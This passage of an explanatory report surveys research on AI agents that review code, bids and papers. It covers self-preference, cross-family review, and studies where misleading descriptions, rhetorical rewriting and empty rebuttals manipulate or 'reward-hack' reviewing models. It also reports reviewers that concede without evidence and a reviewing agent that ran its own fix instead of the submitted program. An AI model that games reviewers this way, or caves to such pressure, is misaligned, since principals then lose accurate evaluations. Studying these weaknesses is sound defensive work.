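A maintainer who wants a reviewer from a different model family also has to know which family the contributor used. Scientific Python asks contributors to disclose their model, which helps if they answer truthfully. Even then, a project that receives work from Claude, Codex and Gemini cannot find one reviewer that differs from all its contributors. It would need at least two reviewers and a rule for assigning them.

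### Stronger or more different

A weaker model from another family might catch fewer faults than a strong model from the contributor's own family. Which one catches more depends on how many of the faults fall in the blind spot that the strong model shares with the contributor. Suppose the strong model catches 90% of ordinary faults but only 20% of those in the shared blind spot, while the weaker model catches 60% of both. The weaker model then catches more overall only if more than about 43% of the faults are in the shared blind spot.

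| Faults in the shared blind spot | Strong, similar reviewer catches | Weaker, different reviewer catches | Both together catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 60% | 93% |
| 43% | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| 70% | 41% | 60% | 76% |

The strong reviewer does better as long as fewer than about 43% of faults are shared. The last column assumes that the project refuses a submission if either reviewer objects, and that the two miss faults of each kind independently. Using both can mean rejecting more good submissions. If each rejects 10% of them, together they will reject between 10% and 20%.

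Which reviewer catches more faults can change if the contributor checks the work before submitting it. Suppose a draft has 100 faults, of which 20 are shared, and the contributor checks it with a strong model similar to the one that wrote it. That check leaves 8 ordinary faults and 16 shared ones. The weaker, different reviewer would now catch about 14 of these 24. Another strong, similar reviewer would catch about 10, and probably fewer, because a model much like it has already missed all of them. So the case for a reviewer from a different model family is strongest when contributors check their own work well.

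A weaker reviewer can make a stronger model's work worse, as happened in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 (both since overtaken) each wrote programs for 116 problems. They then reviewed the drafts without running any code, and the reviewer wrote the final program. Codex solved 71.6% of the problems alone, 84.5% after reviewing its own drafts and 89.7% after Claude reviewed them. Claude solved 91.4% both alone and after reviewing its own drafts, but only 82.8% after Codex reviewed them, because Codex fixed 3 programs and broke 13.

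A reviewing agent that can only accept or reject would not break working programs, but it might reject them. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that each judge underrated models more accurate than itself. If a judge gets a question wrong, it marks the right answer as a mistake. A weak reviewer could therefore wrongly reject many submissions from the best contributors.

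Reviewers are hard to compare because they differ in how readily they object as well as in their blind spots. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) compared two reviewers of code written by Anthropic's Claude Haiku: an OpenAI model and a stronger Claude model. Over eight readings, the OpenAI model blocked 30.0% of faulty programs and 16.0% of correct ones, while the Claude model blocked only about 4% and 3%. But when Dong also counted advisory objections, the Claude model flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and the OpenAI model 34.5%. The Claude model also flagged more of the correct programs. The two models ran with different randomness settings, which further complicates the comparison. A maintainer should compare how many faulty programs each reviewer accepts when both reject about the same share of correct ones.

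The comparison also needs more than a few examples. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran a review pipeline three times on each of eight cases. In two batches that began with identical prompts, the pipeline found the planted fault in 15 of 24 first-round attempts in one batch and 20 of 24 in the other. A project that tried a different reviewer in each batch could easily have mistaken that variation for a real difference between the reviewers.

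### Letting the reviewer run the code

A reviewer from the same model family as the contributor can still get independent evidence by running the program. For example, the program might print the wrong date, exposing a bug the reviewer missed when reading the code. This option is useful when the maintainer already has a strong reviewer and doesn't want to replace it with a weaker one.

A reviewing agent that is allowed to run code may not run the submission. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which a coding agent with this permission judged 157 faulty programs and 143 correct ones. The agent executed commands in 171 of the 300 cases, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the original program as given in one case. The agent accepted none of the faulty programs but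 rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, about twice the average for six reviewers that couldn't run code (8.8%).

Its perfect record on the faulty programs is therefore weak evidence for the value of running code. The agent may just have been strict, since a chat model from the same company, without tools, rejected 16.8% of the same correct programs. A maintainer who relies on execution should require a log showing that the submitted version ran unchanged, and should run the code in isolation in case it is harmful.

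The choice of tests matters as much as running them. If the contributing agent wrote the tests, they probably reflect its understanding of the task, so code that passes them may still contain the original mistake. Dong found that one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 of 56. The added sentence may also have raised the false alarm rate on correct programs by about 12 percentage points, though that estimate was very uncertain.

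### A written specification

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that AI review is circular when nobody has written down what the code must do, because the reviewer can check the code only against itself and not against what anyone intended. A model from another family lacks that information too. Zietsman would first have people write executable scenarios, each stating a situation and the required result, and run them automatically. AI reviewers would then look only for problems that scenarios can't express, such as poor structure.

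Zietsman's experiments support a narrower claim. In the first, Claude reviewed five functions with textbook faults, such as a missing leap-year rule. Without a specification, it found every fault in all five attempts. A reviewer knows in general how code should behave, so it can compare the code with that knowledge as well as checking whether the code is consistent with itself.

Results were mixed for faults that broke the conventions of a particular trade. Claude found three of these five faults every time and a fourth in four attempts out of five. It always missed the fifth, a function that estimated interest rates by a method that bond markets don't use. In a later test with four reviewing products, Gemini always caught an error in a function that swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude always missed it and called the swapped figures correct. None of the four products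 detected that another function broke a rule about which medical codes may be a patient's main diagnosis.

The scenarios caught every fault, but this proves little, because whoever wrote them already knew where the faults were, as Zietsman acknowledges. An accident in the experiment is more informative, because it shows that even a plain sentence can give a reviewer something to check against. The descriptions inside the trade-convention functions initially stated the correct conventions, and Claude was comparing the code with them, so Zietsman had to remove them to test review without a specification.

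Dong's results also suggest that missing specifications cause missed faults. Reviewers from three model families all missed 57 of 110 faulty programs in every reading. Two model raters judged that for 44 of the 57, the written task did not settle what the program should have done. The link is plausible, because a reviewer can hardly enforce a requirement that nobody has stated. But the ratings are suggestive at best, because Dong collected them after seeing the results and one rater was the agent that had run the study.

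A specification can't remove every shared error. Knight and Leveson's students worked from a carefully corrected one and still made the same mistakes in geometry. Two agents can misread a sentence in the same way, but an executable scenario gives the same result however they read it. The scenario can still be wrong, particularly if the contributing agent wrote it along with the code. The maintainer should write or approve the scenarios, and may want to keep some private so that contributors can't tailor their work to them. Scenarios for a single change also don't show whether the project wanted it.

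### Evidence the contributor did not supply

If a submission rests on false information, a second model that reads the same information may well approve it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that voting "counts endorsements" and does not test whether the evidence supports a claim. Several models may agree only because they all relied on the same instruction or reference answer.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, compared the effects of changing a reviewer's model and changing its evidence. Agents proposed actions on data systems, such as restarting a job or changing a database's structure, and a proposal passed only if two checks approved it. The first check read data from the same upstream source as the proposing agent. The researchers varied both the model and the source for the second check. The table gives the share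 of 849 unsafe proposals that passed.

| Model used for the second check | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source cut approvals by about 41 percentage points, while changing the model cut them by about 11. This supports looking for new evidence before a new model, but the size of the gap depends on the faults the researchers chose. Many involved out-of-date information, which a fresh source can expose but a different model reading the old data usually can't. When only the shared source was out of date, the approval rate for two different models fell from 81.7% to 7.3% with the independent source. When every source was out of date, the approval rate was still 41.4%.

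The reviewer also has to understand the evidence. Zheng and colleagues used checking models small enough to run on a laptop, and the advantage disappeared when the questions were about financial tables. One model rejected every answer, and the other approved 17% of unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read a correct one.

When the second check used an independent source, also using a different model reduced unsafe actions from 14.7% to 10.1% of all tasks. But the share of tasks completed safely fell from 45.3% to 27.5%, because the different model rejected many good proposals. A project that values throughput might reasonably change only the source.

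Independent evidence for a code change could be the maintainer's own reproduction of the bug. For a bid, it could be confirmation from the insurer instead of the attached certificate. Two websites that repeat the supplier's press release count as one source, because an error in the release would appear in both.

A contributor who supplies all the evidence can make it consistent. Dong tested this with research reports that came with a results file and a log of the computation. An automatic check flagged all 49 reports whose numbers didn't match the other files, but none of the 25 whose false results were consistent across all three. A model reviewer that read the reports for plausibility flagged 23 of those 25. Rerunning the computation would provide evidence that the contributor hadn't prepared.

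Even independent evidence can go out of date before the decision takes effect. In 36 trials on a live database, Zheng and colleagues changed the data between the last check and the action. Every policy that relied only on models' checks carried out the same 12 unsafe actions. When the database itself checked all the conditions as part of carrying out the action, it allowed no unsafe actions in those trials or in the 180 others. A code project has the same gap if a contributor can add a commit between the review and the merge. It can close the gap by merging only the exact version the agent reviewed.

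## When machine-written text scores better than it should

A reviewing agent may also give a submission credit it hasn't earned. If a bid that a model drafted scores higher than an equally good one that a person wrote, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The reviewing agent's model favours its own output.
- Language models favour machine-written text in general, whichever model wrote it.
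- The reviewing agent rewards a polished style, which any contributor can add with a rewriting tool.

The buyer needs to know why machine-written bids score higher. If the agent's model favours its own output, the buyer can switch to another model, but switching won't help if all models favour machine-written text. If style is the cause, a supplier who wrote their own bid can catch up by having a tool polish it, and the scores will then partly reflect who used the tool.

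An experiment could separate the explanations by using four versions of the same bid with identical facts: one written by a person, one by model A, one by model B, and the person's version polished by a third model. Models A and B and a group of people would score all four without being told who wrote them. If models are biased toward their own output, A will score its own version higher than B scores it. If models are biased toward machine-written text in general, both will rate the two machine versions above the person's by a wider margin than people do. If style explains the preference, the polished version will score about as well as the machine ones. Researchers have mostly run parts of this experiment separately.

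### Models judging their own output

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did, and all eight favoured their own answers. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. In simulated consultations with patients, it was about half as large.

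Every judge ranked the same answers, so a model's skill at writing them can't explain the gap. The gap might arise because a model writes and judges by the same standard. If that standard includes mentioning drug interactions, for example, the model will probably mention them in its own answers and score other answers higher for doing so. The buyer might not call that bias, but a contributor who uses the same model as the judge still gains from it.

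The preference extends to other models in the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families judge pairs of answers, but never their own. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, and the average for all four families was 6.7. In an earlier comparison, the preference had appeared to be 16 points for Qwen and zero for Yi, but that mixed bias with quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

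Familiarity may explain much of AI judges' preference for text from their own model family. On average, word fragments were about twice as predictable to a judge in its own family's text as in other families' text. Adjusting for predictability reduced the preference by 61%, though this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

A model may also vote for its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often voted for that answer too. When the researchers reproduced four earlier studies with this control, it accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

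The remainder varied widely between models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, a small Llama model gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of its vote on average, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. A large Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 62%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models'.

Much of what looks like self-preference may therefore be the shared blind spot. The blind spot may also explain part of the gap in the medical study, because a model that makes a clinical error in its answer will probably miss it when ranking. Self-preference and a blind spot both hurt the buyer, but an agent with a blind spot will also accept a bid from another model that contains the same error.

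### Product descriptions and résumés

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested the broader preference for machine-written text. The researchers collected descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had models write new ones. Models then chose between items based on the two descriptions, seeing each pair in both orders. To check whether the machine-written descriptions were simply better, 13 research assistants made the same choices without knowing which descriptions were machine-written.

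| Item described | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Research papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The product result is the hardest to explain by differences in quality, because people preferred the human descriptions while models preferred GPT-4's. For films, the gap between models and people disappeared when the text came from the older GPT-3.5 (56% for models, 57% for people). The study had few human raters and used models that have long since been replaced, so it is better evidence that the preference exists than of how large it is now.

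In hiring, both applicants and employers can use models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. They had models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. A model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the one it judged stronger.

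After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models showed a bias of 67–82% towards their own summaries. The bias is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the person's, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it would choose its own about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%. Three of the models chose their own summaries even when human raters had judged the person's to be better.

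Models did not consistently favour their own summaries over those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own. With human ratings as the measure of quality, none of these differences was statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues call all of this self-preference, but their main tests don't show how a model chooses between a person's summary and another model's. That comparison would show whether GPT-4o favours its own writing or machine writing in general. The large bias against people and the inconsistent results between models suggest that much of the effect is a general preference for machine writing.

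The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four résumés from ten. The ten were two versions of five candidates' résumés, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by that same model. The versions with the model's summary were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in jobs such as sales and accounting. Real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications, so the summary would probably matter less in an actual pool.

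Applicants can benefit even when they write the summary themselves and the models only revise it. In that case, the bias was generally smaller but still large.

### Rewriting papers for a higher score

The clearest test of what rewriting can do comes from research papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should not write paper reviews until they preserve the variety of expert opinion and resist gaming. The researchers tested current systems on both requirements.

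To measure variety, they converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and wording. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts discuss similar things in similar language. One measure averages the similarity over every pair of reviews of the same paper, and the other over reviews of different papers.

| Reviews compared | Same paper | Different papers |
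|---|---|---|
| Human reviews from ICLR | 0.811 | 0.470 |
| AI reviews | 0.882 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

The AI figures come from reviews that the researchers generated for 60 papers. Some of the similarity between reviews of different papers is repeated wording. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The comparison is also between one model reviewing many papers and many people reviewing a few each, and a single person who reviewed all 60 would probably repeat themselves too. But a conference that installs one reviewing agent would also be replacing many reviewers with one.

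The difference was much smaller among the 75,800 actual ICLR 2026 reviews. Those that a detector labelled fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest.

The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people. Human reviewers often disagree with each other, so the low correlation with their scores is hard to interpret without knowing how much they agree. In the actual conference reviews, human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, perhaps partly because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

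For the gaming test, a model rewrote each of the 60 papers in a single pass. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the result. The researchers tested all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. The average score rose by 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

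A gain of 0.45 won't get a very weak paper or bid accepted, but it could change the outcome for one close to the cut-off. The rewritten papers used more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". They also became more like each other. Some changes went beyond style, and Baumann and colleagues describe most of these as invented interpretations that the results didn't support. A paper with such interpretations added could score higher while becoming less accurate.

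Both rewriting models came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's reviewing models tended to raise their scores for rewritten text more than Claude did. The researchers see this as consistent with self-preference. But none of the rewriters was a Claude model, so OpenAI's reviewers could also be responding more to any rewriting. Claude's scores rose as well, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation.

The 0.45 reflects more than style. The rewriting model worked from an AI review of the paper and may have addressed some of its criticisms. One of the four sets of instructions also included an explicit request for text that would manipulate the reviewer.

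Baumann and colleagues respond to several objections, including the claim that rewriting makes papers better. They agree that AI can improve readability, but reply that these rewrites added no science and had no human oversight, and that papers would still grow more alike. To argue that the higher scores are undeserved, they rely on an analysis of which words changed. Blind scores from people who read both versions, as in the product study, would have been more convincing, because a clearer paper may deserve a slightly higher mark.

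Another objection is that human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent. The researchers answer that people make different errors, which partly cancel out when a conference combines their reviews, while models tend to make the same ones. Learning to please one human reviewer teaches an author little about the next, but the same rewrite raised scores from all three models. This is their strongest reply, and it applies equally when a buyer sends every bid to one reviewing agent.

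They argue that expecting better models to solve the problem doesn't justify using systems that fail today, and that even with better models, someone would still have to answer for the decisions. They accept that conferences can't reliably enforce a ban on AI, and they don't propose one. They object only to automating judgements that affect acceptance before anyone has tested the system.

### When weak papers look like favoured papers

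If reviewing models give higher scores to machine-written text, AI-assisted reviews might be especially favorable to AI-assisted papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this effect in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted the text as AI-assisted if that share was above 15%.

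At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by 0.25 points for papers without AI assistance and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. The 0.38-point difference at first seemed to show that AI-assisted reviews favored AI-assisted papers.

But AI-assisted papers were also weak more often, and AI-assisted reviews were more lenient to weak papers, whether or not AI had helped write them. The invented figures below show how these two facts can make AI-assisted reviews appear to favour AI-assisted papers.

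| Papers | Share that are weak | Extra points if weak | Extra points if strong | Average extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI assistance | 40% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| AI-assisted | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |

The reviewers in this example treat equally good papers identically, yet AI-assisted papers appear to receive twice the bonus.

To control for differences between papers, Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of review on 10,945 papers that had received both. The extra leniency fell from 0.38 to 0.10. When they also divided the papers into four quality bands, using a separate human review to judge quality, they found no statistically significant difference in any band. Each band contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, so the analysis could have missed a modest preference.

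This result doesn't contradict the rewriting experiment. People chose the scores in the conference reviews, even if a model helped with the text, whereas Baumann and colleagues had models score two versions of the same paper. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers on its own, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7, whatever their quality. A principal should check for this before looking for subtler biases, because a reviewing agent that gives almost everything the same score can't separate good work from bad.

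### What happens when the contributor discloses AI use

A label can change a score even when the work stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models wrote nothing, so the selections carried no trace of their prose style. When the models judged these selections blind, they showed no overall self-preference after the researchers accounted for the selections' quality and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little. On every criterion, at least 81% of each excluded judge's ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

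The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. The same labels on research proposals changed the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10.

Contributors are more likely to disclose that they used AI than to claim that they used the reviewer's own model. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested such statements on 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires authors to describe their AI use. They changed only the section describing AI use and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers.

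Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any of the six reviewers' scores, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Three of the six gave significantly lower scores when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had checked each step. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, took off 0.48 points out of 10 when it gave only a rating and 0.32 when it wrote a review first. All six lowered their scores, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when the statement said that AI had done everything.

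The researchers also simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers that one AI reviewer rates highest. Some accepted papers would be rejected if the same reviewer rated them again, because its ratings vary. In the settings where the agent statement had significantly lowered ratings, it caused a further 8 to 18% of the accepted papers to be rejected. These figures apply when one author discloses an agent's work and all the others report no AI use. If every author made the same disclosure, the ranking might change much less.

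Each kind of AI use had only one wording, so it isn't clear which part of the agent statement the reviewers reacted to. But an author who knows about the penalty has a reason to understate what the agent did. A reviewing agent could reward machine-written prose and also mark down the contributor for disclosing it.

### What the reviewer's principal can do

A principal could have one tool rewrite every submission in the same plain style before the reviewing agent scores it. Chae and colleagues' story experiment gives this some support, because blind self-preference disappeared when style could have no effect. But choosing story elements is very different from writing a bid. The researchers also normalised the style of their research proposals, but their labelled test paired proposals that had already received similar blind scores, so it can't show whether normalising removed a bias.

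However, normalising may introduce errors, as the rewriting models did with research papers, and it will hide unclear writing where clarity is part of the job. The principal should keep the original and check any important fact against it.

Hiding the source is easier and protects against bias caused by labels, but it does much less about bias caused by the text itself. The eight medical judges favoured their own answers without being told who had written them, and revealing the names slightly weakened the preference. The agent can also be told to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text, but the results vary. In the hiring study, this instruction cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o.

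Xu and colleagues got a larger reduction by adding two small models and taking a majority vote, which brought GPT-4o's bias down to 30%. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have halved the bias to 41%, because the tosses would sometimes outvote GPT-4o at random. Lower bias alone therefore doesn't show that a panel judges well, and a principal who uses one should check that it still picks the better submission. If the panel compares submissions in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders, since Awuni and colleagues' judges changed their choice in 55% of cases when the order changed.

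Scoring against evidence from outside the text goes further, because better writing doesn't change whether a test passes. A list of criteria isn't enough, since the medical judges favoured themselves even with one. The earlier experiments with independent sources show that outside evidence can stop bad proposals, but they didn't test whether it removes a preference for machine-written text. Leysen and colleagues would use AI reviewers mainly for evidence-based checks, such as reproducing results and checking references, and leave judgements of novelty and importance to people.

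If contributors declare which model they used, assigning a reviewer from another family may reduce self-preference as well as shared blind spots. Awuni and colleagues' 6.7 points are a rough guide to the possible benefit, although their models were small by current standards and a reviewer from another family may still favour machine-written text. The declaration should go to whoever assigns the reviews. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider requiring the declaration but not showing it to the AI reviewer, so that an author can describe an agent's work without risking a lower score from that reviewer.

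## Keeping the contributor's arguments from deciding the verdict

Even a reviewing agent with no bias towards machine-written text has to read what the contributor says about the work. A pull request comes with a description, a bid with references from earlier customers, and a criticised paper with a reply from its authors. Some of this is information the agent needs, and some is adversarial persuasion. A submission may also contain an injected instruction, which the agent may obey instead of treating as content to review. All of this reaches the agent as text, mixed in with the work it has to judge.

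### The description attached to a submission

The effect of a description is easiest to measure when the work stays the same. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable to attack, and changed only the sentence that accompanied the code. The main test used 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and the repaired version of each. The last column of the table gives the range across the eight models.

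| Subject of the sentence | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Extra vulnerable code flagged after the alarming version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A principal security engineer | A newly hired junior developer | −4 to +24 points |
| Earlier automated check | Marked the code safe | Marked the code vulnerable | −9 to +41 points |
| Stakes | Recognising safe code prevents delays | Missing a vulnerability can cause a breach | +14 to +36 points |

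The alarming versions made the models flag more of both the vulnerable and the repaired code, by almost the same margin, so the models didn't get better at finding faults. In the tests that named an author, 49–55% of the code they flagged was vulnerable. Guessing would have done about as well, since half the code in the set was vulnerable. The sentence mostly changed how readily the models objected. A reviewer that is better at this task might be harder to sway, and the researchers' ten-word limit on explanations may have held the models back.

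In practice, the sentence about stakes would come from the reviewing agent's own principal. When the models were told that recognising safe code prevents delays, the share of vulnerable code they flagged was on average 25 percentage points lower than with a neutral prompt. The warning about a breach hardly changed that share. A maintainer who instructs an agent to keep the queue moving may therefore get more false acceptances and fewer false rejections.

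Agents that can search the whole project can still be persuaded. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) paired code changes that reintroduce known security faults with 15 kinds of misleading description, and had eight reviewing agents approve or reject them. The most successful descriptions appealed to something the agent couldn't see, such as an earlier approval or the needs of other software. The weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the changes with these descriptions, while the three strongest still rejected most. The agents more often caught claims they could check against the change itself, such as a mention of tests that the submission didn't contain. Two of the weaker agents took a statement that another AI agent had written the code as a sign that the code was harmless.

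These rates describe hard cases, because the researchers kept only submissions that at least one of two small models had already approved. The set also contains no good changes, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Each agent judged each submission only once, so chance may partly explain why an agent approved a change under one description and rejected it under another.

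Presentation also affects scores for research papers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, gave two AI referees 100 papers from ICLR 2025. Attributing a paper to a leading laboratory raised its score by an average of 0.25 points out of 10, and attributing it to a little-known institution lowered it by 0.72. Rewording the main claims more cautiously lowered the score by 0.39 points, which penalises authors for being candid about uncertainty. Bolder wording didn't help. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), presenting the evidence more favourably produced the largest gain, raising the overall score by up to 0.93 points.

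*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the contributor's description, commit messages and code comments restored detection in every case where that text had misled the reviewer. But a maintainer can't simply discard descriptions, because a description may be the only place where the contributor explains what the change is for.

### The reply after a rejection

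A contributor who disputes a rejection may well be right. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classifies 17,500 CodeRabbit comments that developers rejected. In 23.7% of cases, the developer had deliberately chosen the design that the agent wanted to change, and in another 10%, the suggestion went beyond the purpose of the pull request. Reviewing agents also overlook existing code. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), one developer tells an agent that the check it wanted is four lines above. An agent that never reconsidered a rejection would wrongly reject contributions in cases like these.

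Agents also raise their scores in response to replies that contain no evidence. After the AI referees had reviewed the 100 papers, Wang and colleagues answered their criticisms with confident replies that offered nothing new. Scores rose by an average of 0.53 points, and none fell. The paper reports in one place that 81% of scores rose and in another that 89% did. The average gain was about as large for papers that ICLR had rejected as for those it had chosen for oral presentation.

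Human reviewers seem harder to persuade. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025, in which 17–23% of scores rose after the authors replied and about 1% fell. Of the overall scores examined in *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), 29.7% changed, mostly by half a point. Authors replying to human reviewers could offer new results, so their replies should have been more persuasive than the empty ones. The comparison is rough, though, since some human reviewers may have kept their scores because they never read the reply.

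Wang and colleagues tested only empty replies, so their experiment can't show whether a good reply would have raised scores further. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) is better suited to that question because its replies range from a full chain of reasoning to a bare answer or a casual "are you sure?". If a reviewing agent concedes as often to the casual question as to the full argument, its concessions are little evidence of the argument's merit.

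Requiring evidence for each concession may help. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one agent reviewed 100 real pull requests while a second criticised its reviews. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The researchers scored the final comments from 0 to 1 by how well they matched those of human reviewers. The pair scored 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer. When the instructions required the agents to settle disputes by citing code, the pair scored 0.533. The researchers found the problem and tested the remedy on the same 100 pull requests, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

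An agent can also give in to pressure without openly changing its position. *SPINE* (2026), a test of how models respond to sustained pressure, records separately whether a model adopts a false claim and whether its reply still includes the correction. A model can avoid adopting the false claim but stop mentioning the correction. A reviewing agent could likewise drop an objection from its final review even though nobody had answered it.

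### The weight of other opinions

A reviewing agent may also see what other people or agents think of the work. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent in charge uses material from those below it. Eight models took part in 12,392 episodes, which the researchers built from the public records of three institutions. The agents acted as judges who had to check lawyers' claims, conference chairs who had to weigh reviews, and committee chairs who had to report witnesses' evidence.

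The judges ruled on 120 cases from the US Supreme Court. In each case, the researchers planted a false procedural fact in one side's arguments, such as the wrong result in the lower court, but left the correct fact in the case record. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%) repeated the false fact as true. Some of that success may be due to memory, since the cases may have been in the models' training data.

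The conference chairs did much worse. For each of 118 ICLR papers, they read four reviews, the authors' rebuttal and the paper itself. In the misleading version, three generic reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one review that cited specific parts of the paper argued for it. The chairs' final decisions agreed with the three generic reviews 48% of the time, from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

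Some of those decisions would have been the same without the reviews. A chair might read the paper and independently disagree with the conference, whose decision wasn't necessarily right. The researchers therefore had each model decide from the paper alone. They also ran every test with two prompts, one with only the role and the task, and one that added the role's duties. In the second, they told the chair making the final decision to decide independently and to override any recommendation that merely counted votes.

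| Average for the eight models | Role and task only | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Decision goes with the generic majority | 48% | 28% |
| Same decision from the paper alone | 31% | 34% |
| Difference | +17 points | −6 points |
| Decision goes with a specific majority that supports the conference's decision | 99% | 91% |

Without the stated duties, the reviews added an average of 17 points. The effect ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 47 points for GLM-5.3, so the raw figures of 20% and 71% both overstate the majority's effect. Stating the duties removed the average effect. It also made the chairs less likely to follow a majority that had given specific reasons, so it seems to have made them rely less on reviewers in general. In the court cases, stating the duties hardly changed how often judges adopted the false fact, but it raised the share of rulings that openly corrected the fact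 from 9% to 25%.

Removing every numerical score from the reviews barely changed the results, so the chairs were responding to the positions in the text. When two specific reviews disagreed with two generic ones, the chairs tended to favor the specific ones, whether or not they supported the conference's decision. That is a weakness when contributors use agents, because an agent can easily add specific detail to almost any argument.

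Adding a second agent gave little protection. The first agent wrote a recommendation, and the second made the final decision after receiving the same paper and reviews. When the reviews were misleading and no duties were stated, the second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases.

The committee chairs often left out the limitations that witnesses had stated for their own claims, such as a small sample. Both stated limitations were missing from 47% of the claims they cited with the plain prompt and 33% with the duties added. The rate is uncertain because three human annotators who checked a sample put it anywhere from 14% to 85%. Even so, a principal who relies on an agent's summary of a contributor's test results should check the original for stated limitations.

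### Claims that an agent can check

Agents did far better at checking a claim against the record than at answering a question of judgement. The court and conference tasks also differed in other ways, such as the length of the documents, so the exact gap means little. But Melo and colleagues found the same pattern in code review, where descriptions that agents could compare with the change swayed them less than appeals to outside approval. A principal can therefore ask contributors for claims that the agent can test. For example, a contributor could replace "the supplier is reliable", which is a matter of opinion, with "the supplier delivered 47 of its last 50 orders on time", which the agent can compare with delivery records.

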